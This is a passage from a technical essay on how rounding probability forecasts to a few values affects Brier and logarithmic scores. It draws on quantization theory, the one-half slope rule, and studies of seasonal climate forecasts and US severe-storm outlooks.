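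The average is the best label for the bin as a whole but not for every event in it. Moving a 12% forecast to 4% adds a penalty of 0.0064, while moving it to 10% would add only 0.0004. These penalties are reversed for the 2% forecasts, which are four times as common, so 4% gives the lower total penalty.

The loss from rounding splits the same way under other proper scores, except that each score's own Bregman divergence replaces the squared difference. *Learning to Rank With Bregman Divergences and Monotone Retargeting* (2012) restates the general theorem that the average divergence from any label equals the average divergence from the mean plus the divergence of the mean from the label. Under the logarithmic score, the loss from using the 10% label in this example is 0.0414, and 61% of that is avoidable. The average is the best label under every score in this family but not necessarily outside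 it, as *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) points out. For example, the best label for this bin would be 0% under the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score.

### When midpoints are good enough

MacKay's forecaster with five bins uses midpoints. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) also use them in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, which rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to coarser scales. They reason that if a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, its expected value is the midpoint. The midpoint is therefore the right choice if forecasts are spread evenly across the bin. They also tried labelling each bin with the average of its forecasts, and report that their findings held up.

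Midpoints also limit the largest possible rounding error, which matters when nobody knows where in the bin the forecasts lie. A label of 10% is at most 10 percentage points from any forecast between 0 and 20%, so the squared rounding error is at most 0.01. With a label of 4%, it would be 0.0256 if the forecast were 20%.

The midpoint error also shrinks quickly as bins get narrower. If the density of forecasts changes smoothly across a bin of width h, the distance between the average and the midpoint is roughly proportional to h². The miscalibration is the square of that distance, so it is roughly proportional to h⁴, while the lost resolution is proportional to h². Doubling the number of bins therefore cuts the lost resolution to about a quarter and the midpoint error to about a sixteenth. The choice of label hardly matters with twenty bins, but with five it can matter more than the merging,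 as it did in the 0–20% bin.

People's forecasts tend to cluster at round numbers. In the geopolitical data, Friedman and colleagues found that 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten per cent and another 25% were other multiples of five per cent. As a result, even a fairly narrow bin can have most of its forecasts at one edge.

Replacing forecasts with the midpoint of their bin usually pulls them towards 50%. Forecasts of rare events cluster near 0 and forecasts of near-certain events cluster near 100%, so the average forecast is below the midpoint in the lowest bin and above it in the highest. Using midpoints therefore makes a calibrated forecaster underconfident.

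### Labels of 0 and 1

The opposite mistake is to choose labels that are too extreme. The calibrated forecaster who uses every value between 0 and 1 equally often scores 0.1667. If she has to give yes-or-no predictions, she has two bins that meet at 50%, labeled 0 and 1.

The events in the lower bin happen 25% of the time and those in the upper bin 75% of the time. Merging the forecasts into two bins adds 0.0208 to her score, bringing it to 0.1875. Each label is also 25 percentage points from its bin's event rate, which adds 0.25², or 0.0625. Her score is then 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time.

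As with Yates's stock analyst, a reader who knows her record can recover the 0.0625 by reading "no" as 25% and "yes" as 75%. Foster and Hart give the opposite case, in which it rains only on odd days. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly, but she loses the same 0.0625 because her probabilities are too close to 50%.

### Rounding near 0

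The error from rounding depends on where the bins lie as well as how many there are. A calibrated forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. With seven equal bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 14.3% and has a midpoint of 7.1%. Rounding the forecast to that midpoint adds 0.0614², or 0.0038, to the expected score, an increase of 38%. If the lowest bin runs from 1% to 5% instead, its midpoint is 3%, and rounding adds 0.0004, or 4%.

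The percentages are large partly because the starting score is so small. Rounding a forecast of 44% to 50% moves it almost as far as rounding 1% to 7.1%, and adds 0.0036 to its expected score, but that is only 1.5% of the starting score of 0.2464. Percentage changes therefore make rounding look worse near 0% and 100% than in the middle. For a forecaster whose questions are mostly near-certainties, they can be very large even when the score itself changes little.

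The 1–5% bin comes from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for intelligence analysts. They assign seven sets of phrases to seven unequal ranges, from "almost no chance" at 1–5% through 5–20%, 20–45%, 45–55%, 55–80% and 80–95% to "almost certain" at 95–99%. The bins at the ends are narrow, but those next to the middle bin are 25 points wide. For the forecaster who uses all values equally often, the loss from rounding is 0.0033 on this scale, with the end bins stretched to 0 and 100%, compared with 0.0017 for seven equal bins. The official scale can do better only if enough forecasts lie near the ends, as they did in the geopolitical tournament, where it lost less accuracy on average than seven equal bins (see "Rounding tests on geopolitical forecasts").

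### Two conditions for the best bins

Telephone engineers worked on the same problem. To send speech digitally, a system samples the signal's voltage and rounds each sample to one of a fixed set of levels. Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, worked out which levels and cut-offs give the smallest average squared error. When the rounded values are a calibrated forecaster's probabilities instead of voltages, that error equals the increase in the Brier score caused by rounding.

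The best bins have to meet two conditions:

1. Each label is the average of the forecasts in its bin.
2. Each edge lies halfway between the labels on either side of it.

The edge condition holds because the loss from rounding a forecast is the squared distance between the forecast and its label, so every forecast should go to the nearest label. Lloyd did this work at Bell Laboratories in 1957, but it wasn't published in a journal for 25 years. In *Quantization*, a history of the subject, Gray and Neuhoff (1998) credit several people with finding the conditions independently, among them Joel Max in 1960. Engineers now usually call them the Lloyd–Max conditions.

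Lloyd's method finds such bins by imposing the conditions in turn, and no step can increase the loss from rounding. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's forecasts become steadily less common from 0 to 1, with density 2(1 − p), so that the base rate is one third. She is allowed two bins and starts with an edge at 50%. The forecasts in the two bins average 22% and 67%, so the edge moves halfway between them, to 44%. The averages then become 20% and 63%, which moves the edge to 42%. The edge eventually settles at 38%.

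| Edge | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% and 75% (midpoints) | 0.0208 |
| 50% | 22% and 67% (averages) | 0.0185 |
| 38% | 18% and 59% (averages) | 0.0155 |

Moving the edge helped her slightly more than correcting the labels. Neither change would help a forecaster who uses all values equally often, because equal bins with midpoint labels already meet both conditions and, as Lloyd showed, are the best choice.

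Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee the best bins. Suppose a calibrated forecaster uses only 10%, 45% and 90%, equally often, and has two bins. If she merges the lower two values, the labels are 27.5% and 90%, the edge is at 59%, and the loss from rounding is 0.020. If she merges the upper two, the labels are 10% and 67.5%, the edge is at 39%, and the loss is 0.034. Both arrangements meet the conditions, and Lloyd's method will stop at whichever it reaches. Gray and Neuhoff cite a sufficient condition from 1964 for avoiding this problem, that the logarithm of the density be concave. It holds for the forecaster whose values thin out steadily, but not for one who favours a few round numbers, so she should try several starting points.

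Midpoint labels don't meet the conditions when bins have unequal widths. On the intelligence scale, the midpoints of the two lowest bins are 3% and 12.5%. The point halfway between them is 7.75%, but the official edge is at 5%. A forecast of 6% is therefore rounded to 12.5%, with a squared rounding error of 0.0042, although rounding it to 3% would give an error of only 0.0009. The same problem occurs wherever a narrow bin meets a wide one. Labelling each bin with the average of its forecasts might fix it. If forecasts averaged 3% in the lowest bin and 7% in the 5–20% bin, the 5% edge would be halfway between the labels.

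Lloyd also proved that the best edge never falls on a value that the forecaster uses with some frequency. If it did, she could move those forecasts to the neighbouring bin without changing the error, since they are equally far from both labels. The move would shift both bins' averages, and updating the labels to match would then reduce the error. Five equal bins have edges at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so they break this rule for anyone who likes round numbers. With midpoint labels, each of those forecasts moves ten points in either direction, the most that any forecast can move on that scale.

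### How narrow to make each bin

With many bins, a formula replaces the trial and error. Let φ(p) be the density of the forecasts and g(p) the density of the labels, so that a bin near p has a width of about 1/(K g(p)), where K is the number of bins. Within a narrow bin the forecasts are roughly even, so each costs a twelfth of the squared width on average. The total is

cost ≈ (1/12K²) ∫ φ(p)/g(p)² dp

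This is smallest when g is proportional to the cube root of φ, which gives

lowest cost ≈ (1/12K²) (∫ φ(p)^(1/3) dp)³

Panter and Dite published the result in 1951, and for evenly spread forecasts it reduces to 1/(12K²). Because of the cube root, bins should be narrower where forecasts are common, but less than proportionally. If forecasts are eight times as dense in one region as in another, the bins there should be half as wide. Each bin then adds about the same amount to the total loss from rounding.

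Suppose a calibrated forecaster's events have a base rate of 10% and her forecasts have density 9(1 − p)⁸, so over a third of them are below 5%. For seven bins, the formula puts the edges at about 4%, 9%, 14%, 21%, 29% and 41%. If each bin is labeled with its average forecast, the rounding loss is about 0.0003. With midpoint labels, the loss is 0.0018 for seven equal bins and 0.0019 for the intelligence scale, so even for her the scale is no improvement on equal bins. Its bottom bin is narrow, but half of her forecasts fall in the next one, which is 15 percentage points wide, and she hardly ever uses the top three.

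All of this requires knowing how the forecasts are distributed. If the distribution could be anything, equal bins give the best guarantee under squared error, according to *Efficient Representation of Large-Alphabet Probability Distributions* (Adler, Tang and Polyanskiy, 2022). If the forecaster isn't calibrated, the labels should be event rates estimated from past outcomes, not average forecasts (see "Choosing and judging bins with a limited record").

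### What changes under the logarithmic score

For small errors, the expected loss under a proper score is half the squared error times a local penalty. In MacKay's list, this penalty is 2 everywhere for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%, so a small error at 1% produces about 25 times the expected loss of the same error at 50%.

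The 1% forecast shows what this means for rounding.

| Label for a 1% forecast | Added Brier score | Added logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 0.0038 (38%) | 0.0438 (78%) |
| 3% | 0.0004 (4%) | 0.0092 (16%) |
| 0% | 0.0001 (1%) | infinite |

In the last row, 0% gets the best Brier score of the three labels because it is nearest to the event's frequency of 1%, but it gets the worst possible logarithmic score because the forecaster has called impossible an event that sometimes happens. MacKay compares such a forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. Friedman and colleagues thought this penalty too severe for their purposes. Forecasts of 0% or 100% made up 19% of their data, and they would have had to alter them all before computing a logarithmic score, so they used the Brier score as their main measure.

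With logarithmic loss, the best label for a given bin is still the average of its forecasts, but the best edges change. Each forecast goes with the label that gives the smaller expected loss, which puts the edge between two labels near 0 below their midpoint. For labels of 3% and 12.5%, the edge is at 6.7% instead of 7.75%.

*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) extends the formula for bin widths to losses that weight errors differently along the probability scale. In one example, a referee who can't remember how often each player fouls sorts the players into a few categories. The referee's loss depends on the wrong decisions that follow, but the method works for any loss that behaves like a weighted squared error when errors are small. The density of labels should be proportional to the cube root of the product of the weight and the density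 of forecasts. For the logarithmic score and evenly spread forecasts, this makes the width of a bin proportional to the cube root of p(1 − p), so a bin near 1% should be about a third as wide as one near 50%.

With only a few bins, the choice between logarithmic and Brier edges makes a modest difference. For five bins and evenly spread forecasts, the best edges are at about 16%, 38%, 62% and 84% under the logarithmic score, and at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% under the Brier score. Using the Brier edges makes the loss from rounding 7% larger than necessary under the logarithmic score, and using the logarithmic edges makes it 8% larger than necessary under the Brier score. The difference grows as bins are added, and with a hundred equal bins the excess loss under the logarithmic score is about 60%, because the end bins shrink too slowly to offset the rising penalty near 0% and 100%.

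The loss can be far larger when nearly all the probabilities are tiny. Adler and colleagues wanted to use few bits per entry to store long lists of probabilities, such as the frequency of each word in a book. A list of 100,000 words has an average probability of 0.001%, so 256 bins of equal width put almost every word in the lowest bin. The loss was about half a bit per entry. It fell to about 0.0001 bits with the same number of bins concentrated near 0. Few forecasters face anything like this, though someone who estimates the annual risk of many rare disasters comes close.

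### Should precision be counted in log-odds?

Some forecasters go further and argue that precision should be measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They reason that 0.1% (once in a thousand times) and 4% (once in twenty-five) are very different forecasts, while 51% and 54.9% are practically the same. Both pairs are 3.9 percentage points apart on a scale with equal steps in probability, but in log-odds the first gap is 24 times as large as the second.

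The Brier score does not support this argument. Reporting 4% when the probability is 0.1% adds 0.0015 to the expected Brier score, and so does reporting 51% when the probability is 54.9%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds 12 times as much as the second. So far this favours the log-odds view, at least for anyone who accepts the logarithmic score.

On a scale with equal steps in log-odds, a step near 50% affects both the logarithmic score and the Brier score much more than a step near 0 or 1. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.5 turns 50% into 60%, and 1% into 1.49%. The error at 50% worsens the logarithmic score 22 times as much as the error at 1%, and the Brier score about 400 times as much. A scale built from such steps would have many values near 0 and 1 that make almost no difference to the score, and too few in the middle.

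| Scale | Width of a bin at 1% relative to one at 50% |
|---|---|
| Best for the Brier score, even spread | 1 |
| Best for the logarithmic score, even spread | 0.34 |
| Safest for the logarithmic score, spread unknown | 0.20 |
| Equal steps in log-odds | 0.04 |

The third scale makes the logarithmic loss from rounding the same at every probability, which requires bin widths proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). Equal steps in log-odds require widths proportional to p(1 − p) itself, so bins near 1% are five times narrower than on the safest scale.

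Equal steps in log-odds could still suit a forecaster who often gives probabilities near 0 or 1. The cube-root rule implies that these steps are best under the logarithmic score if the density of forecasts is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p))², and under the Brier score if it is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p))³. Neither density is possible over the whole range from 0 to 1, because the total area under it would be infinite. Both are possible between 1% and 99%, but even the one for the logarithmic score requires forecasts near 1% to be over 600 times as dense as forecasts near 50%.

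Log-odds are convenient for arriving at a forecast because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale, but this doesn't determine how finely to report the forecast. For someone who forecasts rare events, the case for distinguishing 1% from 3% is strong under the logarithmic score, but under the Brier score it depends on how many of her forecasts are that low.

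## When rounding improves the score: overconfident and noisy forecasts

Rounding worsens the expected Brier score of any calibrated forecaster if it merges forecasts that were different. It can improve a miscalibrated forecaster's score, because it removes some of her mistakes along with some of her information. UNC stays the same, so her score improves only if REL falls by more than RES.

Suppose two forecasters each say 5% for half of their events and 15% for the other half, and both now have to say 10% every time.

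| | Event rates for 5% and 15% | Fall in REL | Fall in RES | Change in BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6% and 14% | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | +0.0015 (worse) |
| Beth | 9% and 11% | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | −0.0015 (better) |

Anna and Beth are both overconfident, but Anna's events differed by eight percentage points, and rounding hides that difference. Beth's differed by only two, so she was mostly wrong to separate them.

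### The one-half rule

Suppose that each bin's label is the average of its forecasts. Rounding then removes the two within-bin terms, WBV − WBC, from the five-term decomposition (see "What merging forecasts into bins removes") and leaves the other three as they were, which gives

change in BS = 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes − variance of forecasts

with both quantities measured inside the bins. A positive change means a worse score.

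Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope s of the least-squares line through the outcomes plotted against the forecasts. For a single bin,

change in BS = (2s − 1) × variance of forecasts

Rounding therefore helps only if the slope inside the bin is below one half, meaning that when the forecast rises by ten points, the event rate rises by less than five points. Anna's slope is 0.8 and Beth's is 0.2.

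To see why the threshold is one half, consider a forecast that lies d above the average forecast in its bin, where the bin is calibrated on average. The event rate for that forecast lies s × d above the average. The forecaster misses this rate by s × d if she reports the average and by (1 − s) × d if she reports her own number. These errors are equal when s is one half.

A calibrated forecaster has a slope of 1, so rounding worsens her score by the full within-bin variance. An underconfident forecaster has a slope above 1, so rounding worsens her score by more than that. For example, the forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones has a slope of 2. Merging her forecasts into 50% worsens her score from 0.0625 to 0.25, an increase of three times the forecasts' variance of 0.0625.

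The change in the formula equals GRES − RES, which Stephenson and colleagues present as the skill lost to binning. When the slope is below one half, this difference is negative, so binning adds skill.

The rule also works when every forecast in the record is different and an analyst can't compute an event rate for each value. The analyst can instead compare the variance of the outcomes in each bin with the variance of the errors (outcome minus forecast), which Foster and Hart mention as an alternative refinement term for the Brier score. If the errors vary more than the outcomes, replacing the forecasts in that bin with their average improves the score.

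Rounding can improve the score in some bins and worsen it in others. A forecaster might have a slope of 0.9 in the middle of the scale and 0.2 near the ends, in which case rounding would help only near the ends. If she has to round everywhere, the net effect is the sum of the effects in all the bins, and bins with widely spread forecasts have the most weight.

### More noise than signal

The same change can be written with event rates in place of outcomes. Let r be the event rate for forecasts of f, so that f − r is the calibration error at that value. Merging lowers RES by the within-bin variance of r. The algebra behind that result also applies to the calibration errors. Their average square in a bin equals the square of their average plus their variance, and rounding leaves only the square of the average. So REL falls by the within-bin variance of f − r, and

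change in BS = variance of event rates − variance of calibration errors

Rounding helps when the calibration errors within a bin have a larger variance than the event rates, because the forecaster's distinctions then contain more noise than signal.

Rounding to bin averages therefore can never make REL worse. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves a similar inequality for a measure of miscalibration based on absolute gaps. A forecaster who publishes the bin averages really does improve her calibration, although she loses resolution. If an analyst uses bins only to draw a diagram, the forecasts don't change and just look better calibrated.

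The most favourable case for rounding is a forecaster who reports more digits than her evidence supports. Suppose that, like MacKay's forecaster, she can only sort events into five groups, which are equally common and have event rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. She adds a random amount of up to ten points in either direction to each rate, perhaps because 34% feels more careful than 30%. Her forecasts are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, and her Brier score is 0.1733. Within each of the five equal bins, the event rate is the same whatever she forecasts, so the slope is zero. Rounding to the midpoints therefore removes all of her miscalibration without reducing her resolution, and her score improves by 0.0033 to 0.1700.

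The noise in her forecasts shows up only within the bins, so a check of her overall calibration would not have given a reason to round them. The least-squares line through all her forecasts has a slope of 0.96, which looks almost perfect.

The gain also depends on where the bins are. If the edges were at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, most bins would combine half of one group with half of the next. For instance, the bin from 10% to 30% would mix events that happen 10% of the time with events that happen 30% of the time. Her score would then get worse by 0.0052. Rounding helps a noisy forecaster only if the scale roughly matches the distinctions she can make, and a standard scale chosen for a whole organisation may not do that for any of its forecasters.

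### Overconfidence along the whole scale

Overconfident forecasters often have a different problem. They can tell 60% from 70%, but all their forecasts are too far from the base rate. A simple model is

event rate = 0.5 + s(p − 0.5)

where p is the forecast and s is now the slope along the whole scale. At s = 0.8, events given 90% happen 82% of the time. At s = 0.4, they happen 66% of the time. Suppose the forecasts are evenly spread and the forecaster rounds them to five equal bins, where the midpoint and the average are the same.

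Her REL is (1 − s)²/12 and her RES is s²/12. The within-bin variance is 1/25 of the total variance, so rounding removes 4% of both REL and RES. Rounding therefore improves her score only if REL is larger than RES.

| Slope s | BS as issued | Rounded to five values | Recalibrated | Recalibrated, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1667 | 0.1700 | 0.1667 | 0.1700 |
| 0.8 | 0.2000 | 0.2020 | 0.1967 | 0.1988 |
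| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2292 | 0.2300 |
| 0.4 | 0.2667 | 0.2660 | 0.2367 | 0.2372 |

At s = 0.8, where overconfidence is already noticeable, rounding worsens the score by 0.002, while recalibration would improve it by 0.0033. At s = 0.4, rounding improves the score by 0.0007, but recalibration would improve it by 0.03, about 45 times as much.

Rounding has so little effect because it leaves the average forecast in each bin unchanged. At s = 0.4, the forecasts between 80% and 100% all become 90%, but the events happen only 66% of the time. This 24-point error is most of the problem, and rounding to the bin average doesn't reduce it.

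The forecaster with s = 0.4 scores 0.2667, worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Rounding helps her for the same reason, because when the slope is the same everywhere, the slope inside each bin equals the slope of the whole record. If that slope is below one half, merging bins always improves the score, all the way down to a single bin. Using two bins would improve her score by 0.0042, and using one would improve it by 0.0167. A five-value scale is therefore never the best choice for a forecaster with a constant slope. If she cannot recalibrate, she should either keep all her values or give every event the same probability.

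A scale with a few values works best for someone whose forecasts have a low slope within the bins and a high slope between them, like the forecaster who adds random digits. Uniformly overconfident forecasts don't have that pattern.

Unlike recalibration, rounding needs no record of past outcomes, but neither does moving every forecast a tenth of the way towards 50%. This small correction improves a forecaster's score by 0.0025 if her true slope is 0.8 and by 0.0092 if it is 0.4. If she was already calibrated, it worsens her score by 0.0008, compared with 0.0033 for rounding to five values. In this model, the correction beats rounding in all three cases.

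### Merging and relabelling together

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes several methods that merge forecasts and recalibrate them in one step. The simplest is histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan introduced in 2001. It sorts forecasts into bins and labels each bin with its observed event rate. A variant, scaling binning, first fits a smooth curve from forecasts to event rates, then cuts the curve into steps.

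With event-rate labels, rounding removes all of REL instead of the part inside the bins, so the test is easier to pass. In the overconfidence model with K equal bins, the gain is (1 − s)²/12 and the loss is s²/(12K²). The forecaster comes out ahead if

s < K/(K + 1)

which is 0.83 for five bins and 0.91 for ten. The forecaster with s = 0.8 therefore loses by rounding to the averages of her forecasts but gains 0.0012 by rounding to event rates.

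That gain comes entirely from the new labels, not from the coarse scale. She would gain another 0.0021 if she recalibrated all her values without merging them. She might still merge them because a short record may not support a separate correction for each value (see "Choosing and judging bins with a limited record").

### Midpoints that pull forecasts inwards

A midpoint label can also correct overconfidence by accident, because it usually pulls forecasts towards 50%. For a bin with average forecast F, event rate R and label c,

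change in BS = (2s − 1) × variance of forecasts + (c − R)² − (F − R)²

The first part is the effect of merging, and the two squares are the effect of moving the label from F to c.

The bin from 0 to 20% again holds 80 forecasts of 2% and 20 of 12%, with an average of 4%, but this time the forecaster is overconfident. The events she puts at 2% happen 10% of the time, and those she puts at 12% happen 20% of the time, so the bin's event rate is 12%.

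| What she reports | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2% and 12% (original forecasts) | 0.1104 |
| 4% for all (bin average) | 0.1120 |
| 10% for all (midpoint) | 0.1060 |
| 8% and 18% (moved up six points, not merged) | 0.1044 |
| 10% and 20% (recalibrated) | 0.1040 |

Replacing her original forecasts with the midpoint improved her score by 0.0044, but that net figure hides a loss from merging. Merging the forecasts made the score worse by 0.0016, while moving the label from 4% to 10% improved it by 0.0060. She could have gained the full 0.0060 by adding six points to each forecast without merging them.

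The midpoint helps only if it is closer to the event rate than the average forecast is, which in this bin requires an event rate above 7%. The calibrated forecaster in the previous section had the same forecasts but an event rate of 4%, so the midpoint added 0.0036 to her score. A test of a coarse scale with midpoint labels is therefore partly a test of whether the forecasters were overconfident. This matters for ordinary forecasters in the geopolitical tournament, because rounding improved some of their extreme estimates (see "Rounding tests on geopolitical forecasts").

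### Seasonal temperatures in the tropics

In *How much does simplification of probability forecasts reduce forecast quality?*, Doblas-Reyes, Coelho and Stephenson (2008) measured both effects in the seasonal forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used forecasts for the tropics (20°N to 20°S) that started on 1 May of each year from 1981 to 2005. The forecast event was a summer temperature in the warmest third of the historical range.

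The forecasting system runs the same climate model several times from slightly different starting conditions. The forecast probability is the share of these runs, called ensemble members, in which the event happens. The live system has 41 members, but the Centre's recreated forecasts for past years have 11, so their probabilities can take only 12 values (0, 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 1). The researchers set the threshold for a warm summer separately for the model and the observations, which corrects for a model that runs too warm or too cold overall. The forecasts were still clearly overconfident.

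They report results as a Brier skill score, the proportion by which a forecast's Brier score is lower than that of a constant base-rate forecast. A skill of 0 means no improvement on the base rate, and 1 means a perfect forecast. Forecasts using the full set of 12 values had a skill of 0.109.

They then sorted the forecasts into between 2 and 12 equal categories and gave each category the average of its forecasts. Skill fell by about 56% with two categories and 17% with five. Most of the loss came from resolution, which fell by up to 36%. Resolution rose quickly up to six categories and then levelled off. REL rose slightly as the categories became narrower, so coarser scales improved calibration, but by much less than they reduced resolution.

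In absolute terms, these losses are similar to the theoretical losses for evenly spread, calibrated forecasts. With a base rate of one third, UNC is 0.222, so a 17% fall from a skill of 0.109 adds about 0.004 to the Brier score. Rounding the evenly spread forecasts to five bins added 0.0033, which was only 4% of their resolution. The percentages are larger here because seasonal forecasts have little skill.

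The one-half rule applies directly because the labels were bin averages. Rounding lowered skill at every number of categories below 12, so the pooled slope within the categories must have been above one half. The forecasts were overconfident, but not enough for rounding to improve skill.

The 90% confidence interval for the skill of the full set excluded zero, but after rounding it did so only with seven or more categories. That cut-off deserves little weight by itself, because the record covers 25 summers, the intervals are very wide, and skill was not much lower with six categories than with seven. The result does show that a coarse scale can make a weak forecasting system's skill undetectable.

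Smaller ensembles make noisier forecasts, so they offer another check on the rule. If the members behave like independent draws, an estimate of a true probability of one third is typically off by about 14 percentage points with 11 members and 21 with five. Doblas-Reyes and colleagues recomputed their results with fewer members.

| Ensemble members | Skill, all values | Lowest skill after rounding | Largest loss |
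|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| 11 | 0.109 | about 0.048 | about 0.061 |

Rounding removed less skill in absolute terms when the forecasts were noisier, as expected from the rule, because noise lowers the slope. But even with five ensemble members, rounding never increased skill, and it could remove over 80% of it. The researchers also used a formula from Ferro (2007) to estimate the skill of an infinitely large ensemble. The estimated skill was higher, and it fell in much the same way as the number of categories decreased.

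With midpoint labels, however, REL was smaller, and the rounded forecasts could have more skill than the unrounded ones. Doblas-Reyes and colleagues attribute this to the labels. The forecasts were too extreme, and moving them inwards to the midpoints was "equivalent to a calibration of the probabilities". Resolution was the same with either kind of label because it does not depend on the labels.

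The improvement was erratic, however. With midpoints, skill no longer rose steadily with the number of categories, and the researchers describe the variations as unexplained. They also write that using fewer categories always reduces forecast quality, whichever label is used, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless they mean resolution. A likely cause of the variations is the way 12 fixed values fall into equal bins. With four categories, the lowest bin runs from 0 to 25% and holds the values 0, 9% and 18%. If these are equally common, they average 9.1%, and the midpoint of 12.5% moves them inwards by 3.4 points on average. With five categories, the lowest bin holds the same three values, but its midpoint is 10%, so the average shift is only 0.9 points. With six, it holds only 0 and 9%, and the average shift is 3.8 points. The size of this accidental correction therefore rises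 and falls as categories are added, regardless of how overconfident the forecasts are.

Doblas-Reyes and colleagues preferred averages for measuring the effect of simplification, but noted that most forecasting centres used midpoints. They recommended giving users quality scores for the simplified probabilities they receive, not only for the full set.

### Severe-storm outlooks

In the United States, the Storm Prediction Center publishes daily maps of the risk of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind. According to its *Convective Outlooks* page, each probability is the chance of severe weather within 25 miles of a given point. For the current day's tornado outlook, forecasters can draw lines only at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. The hail and wind outlooks leave out 2% and 10%.

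The usual method of scoring these maps gives each place the value of the innermost line around it. A place just inside the 5% line and one just outside the 15% line both count as 5%, and everything outside the lowest line counts as zero, so each bin is labelled with its bottom edge. If a forecaster's underlying probabilities were calibrated and spread evenly across a bin of width h, this rounding would worsen the average score by h²/3, three quarters of which would come from using the bottom edge as the label instead of the midpoint. With the midpoint, the loss would be h²/12.

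Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, scored the maps this way, then scored them again with probabilities that rose smoothly from one line to the next. They used 2,922 same-day outlooks from 2009 to 2016, and over 1,500 each for the next day and the day after.

| Outlook | Skill with fixed values | Skill with smooth values | Share of skill lost to fixed values |
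|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes, day 1 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 17% |
| Hail, day 1 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 21% |
| Wind, day 1 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 28% |
| Any severe weather, day 2 | 0.055 | 0.066 | 17% |
| Any severe weather, day 3 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 30% |

All five differences were statistically significant. The smooth version also used a much finer grid, which might have affected the scores. But forecasters draw only one line, at 10%, for the most intense storms, so those outlooks had nothing to smooth. For them, the finer grid alone changed skill by at most 0.001.

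Smoothing can only raise a probability or leave it unchanged, so it affects calibration as well as resolution. It improved calibration for tornadoes, which had occurred more than 10% of the time in places with a fixed value of 5%. Part of the gain for tornadoes therefore came from correcting values that were too low. Hail and wind are better evidence about the effect of merging probabilities into a few values. Their fixed values were already reasonably well calibrated, and smoothing made them too high. Their skill still rose, so the gain must have come from resolution.

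Smoothing improved the hail and wind scores mostly in summer, raising skill by over 0.1 in July. It made little difference during the rest of the year, and sometimes made the hail score slightly worse. Tornado outlooks gained less overall, which Herman and colleagues attributed to the extra lines at 2% and 10%.

The result shows that the distance from a line carries information that the fixed values leave out. It is not quite a test of rounding, because the smooth values are a reconstruction, and nobody knows what probability the forecasters would have given for a place halfway between two lines.

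Loken and Clark, in *2019 DTC Visitor Program Final Report*, avoided this problem by starting with continuous forecasts. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning model, to turn the output of a seven-member weather ensemble into storm probabilities. They then scored its forecasts for 629 days between 2015 and 2017 twice, once unchanged and once restricted to the Storm Prediction Center's official values.

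The continuous version had the best skill for every hazard. The difference mattered most for the most intense wind and hail, where the continuous forecasts clearly beat the official outlooks but the truncated ones did not convincingly do so. Loken and Clark trace the advantage to probabilities below 10%, which improved both resolution and reliability. The official scale has no value between 0 and 10% for these events, although almost all useful forecasts of a rare event lie in that range. This is a real case of the rare-event forecaster whose predictions all fall in the lowest bin, and labeling that bin zero makes the problem worse.

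Loken, Clark and Karstens (2020) found in *Generating Probabilistic Next-Day Severe Weather Forecasts* that the truncated probabilities often still matched or beat the official outlooks. In *The creation and analysis of next-day random forest-based high-impact weather forecasts*, Loken also converted the official outlooks to continuous values. He concluded that the freedom to use any number explained only part of the model's advantage over the human forecasters.

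The Storm Prediction Center has worked on converting the lines its forecasters draw into a probability for every point on the map, so that forecasters could keep drawing only a handful of lines. Karstens, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancements to Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, list this conversion among several projects then close to completion.

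## Choosing and judging bins with a limited record

Every example so far used known event rates. A real forecaster has to estimate them from a finite record, usually by sorting her forecasts into bins. The bins can misrepresent her calibration, and they limit how well she can correct her errors.

### What a calibration chart can hide

A calibration chart, or reliability diagram, plots the event rate in each bin against the bin's average forecast or its midpoint. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points should lie close to the diagonal.

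Suppose she says 12% and 18% equally often, but the events she puts at 12% happen 18% of the time, and those she puts at 18% happen 12% of the time. These errors cancel in a single bin from 10% to 20%, so its point lies exactly on the diagonal, although the true REL is 0.06², or 0.0036. The chart also doesn't show that she ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

Chance produces the opposite mistake. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster uses ten values (5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%) ten times each. Among ten events with a 55% chance, the observed rate typically misses 55% by about 16 points. For a value p that she uses n times, the expected squared gap is p(1 − p)/n. REL weights this gap by n/N, so n cancels:

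expected REL = (1/N) Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

For her hundred forecasts this comes to 0.017, although her true REL is zero. The overconfident forecaster, whose forecasts of 10% and 70% were each off by ten points, had an REL of only 0.0100.

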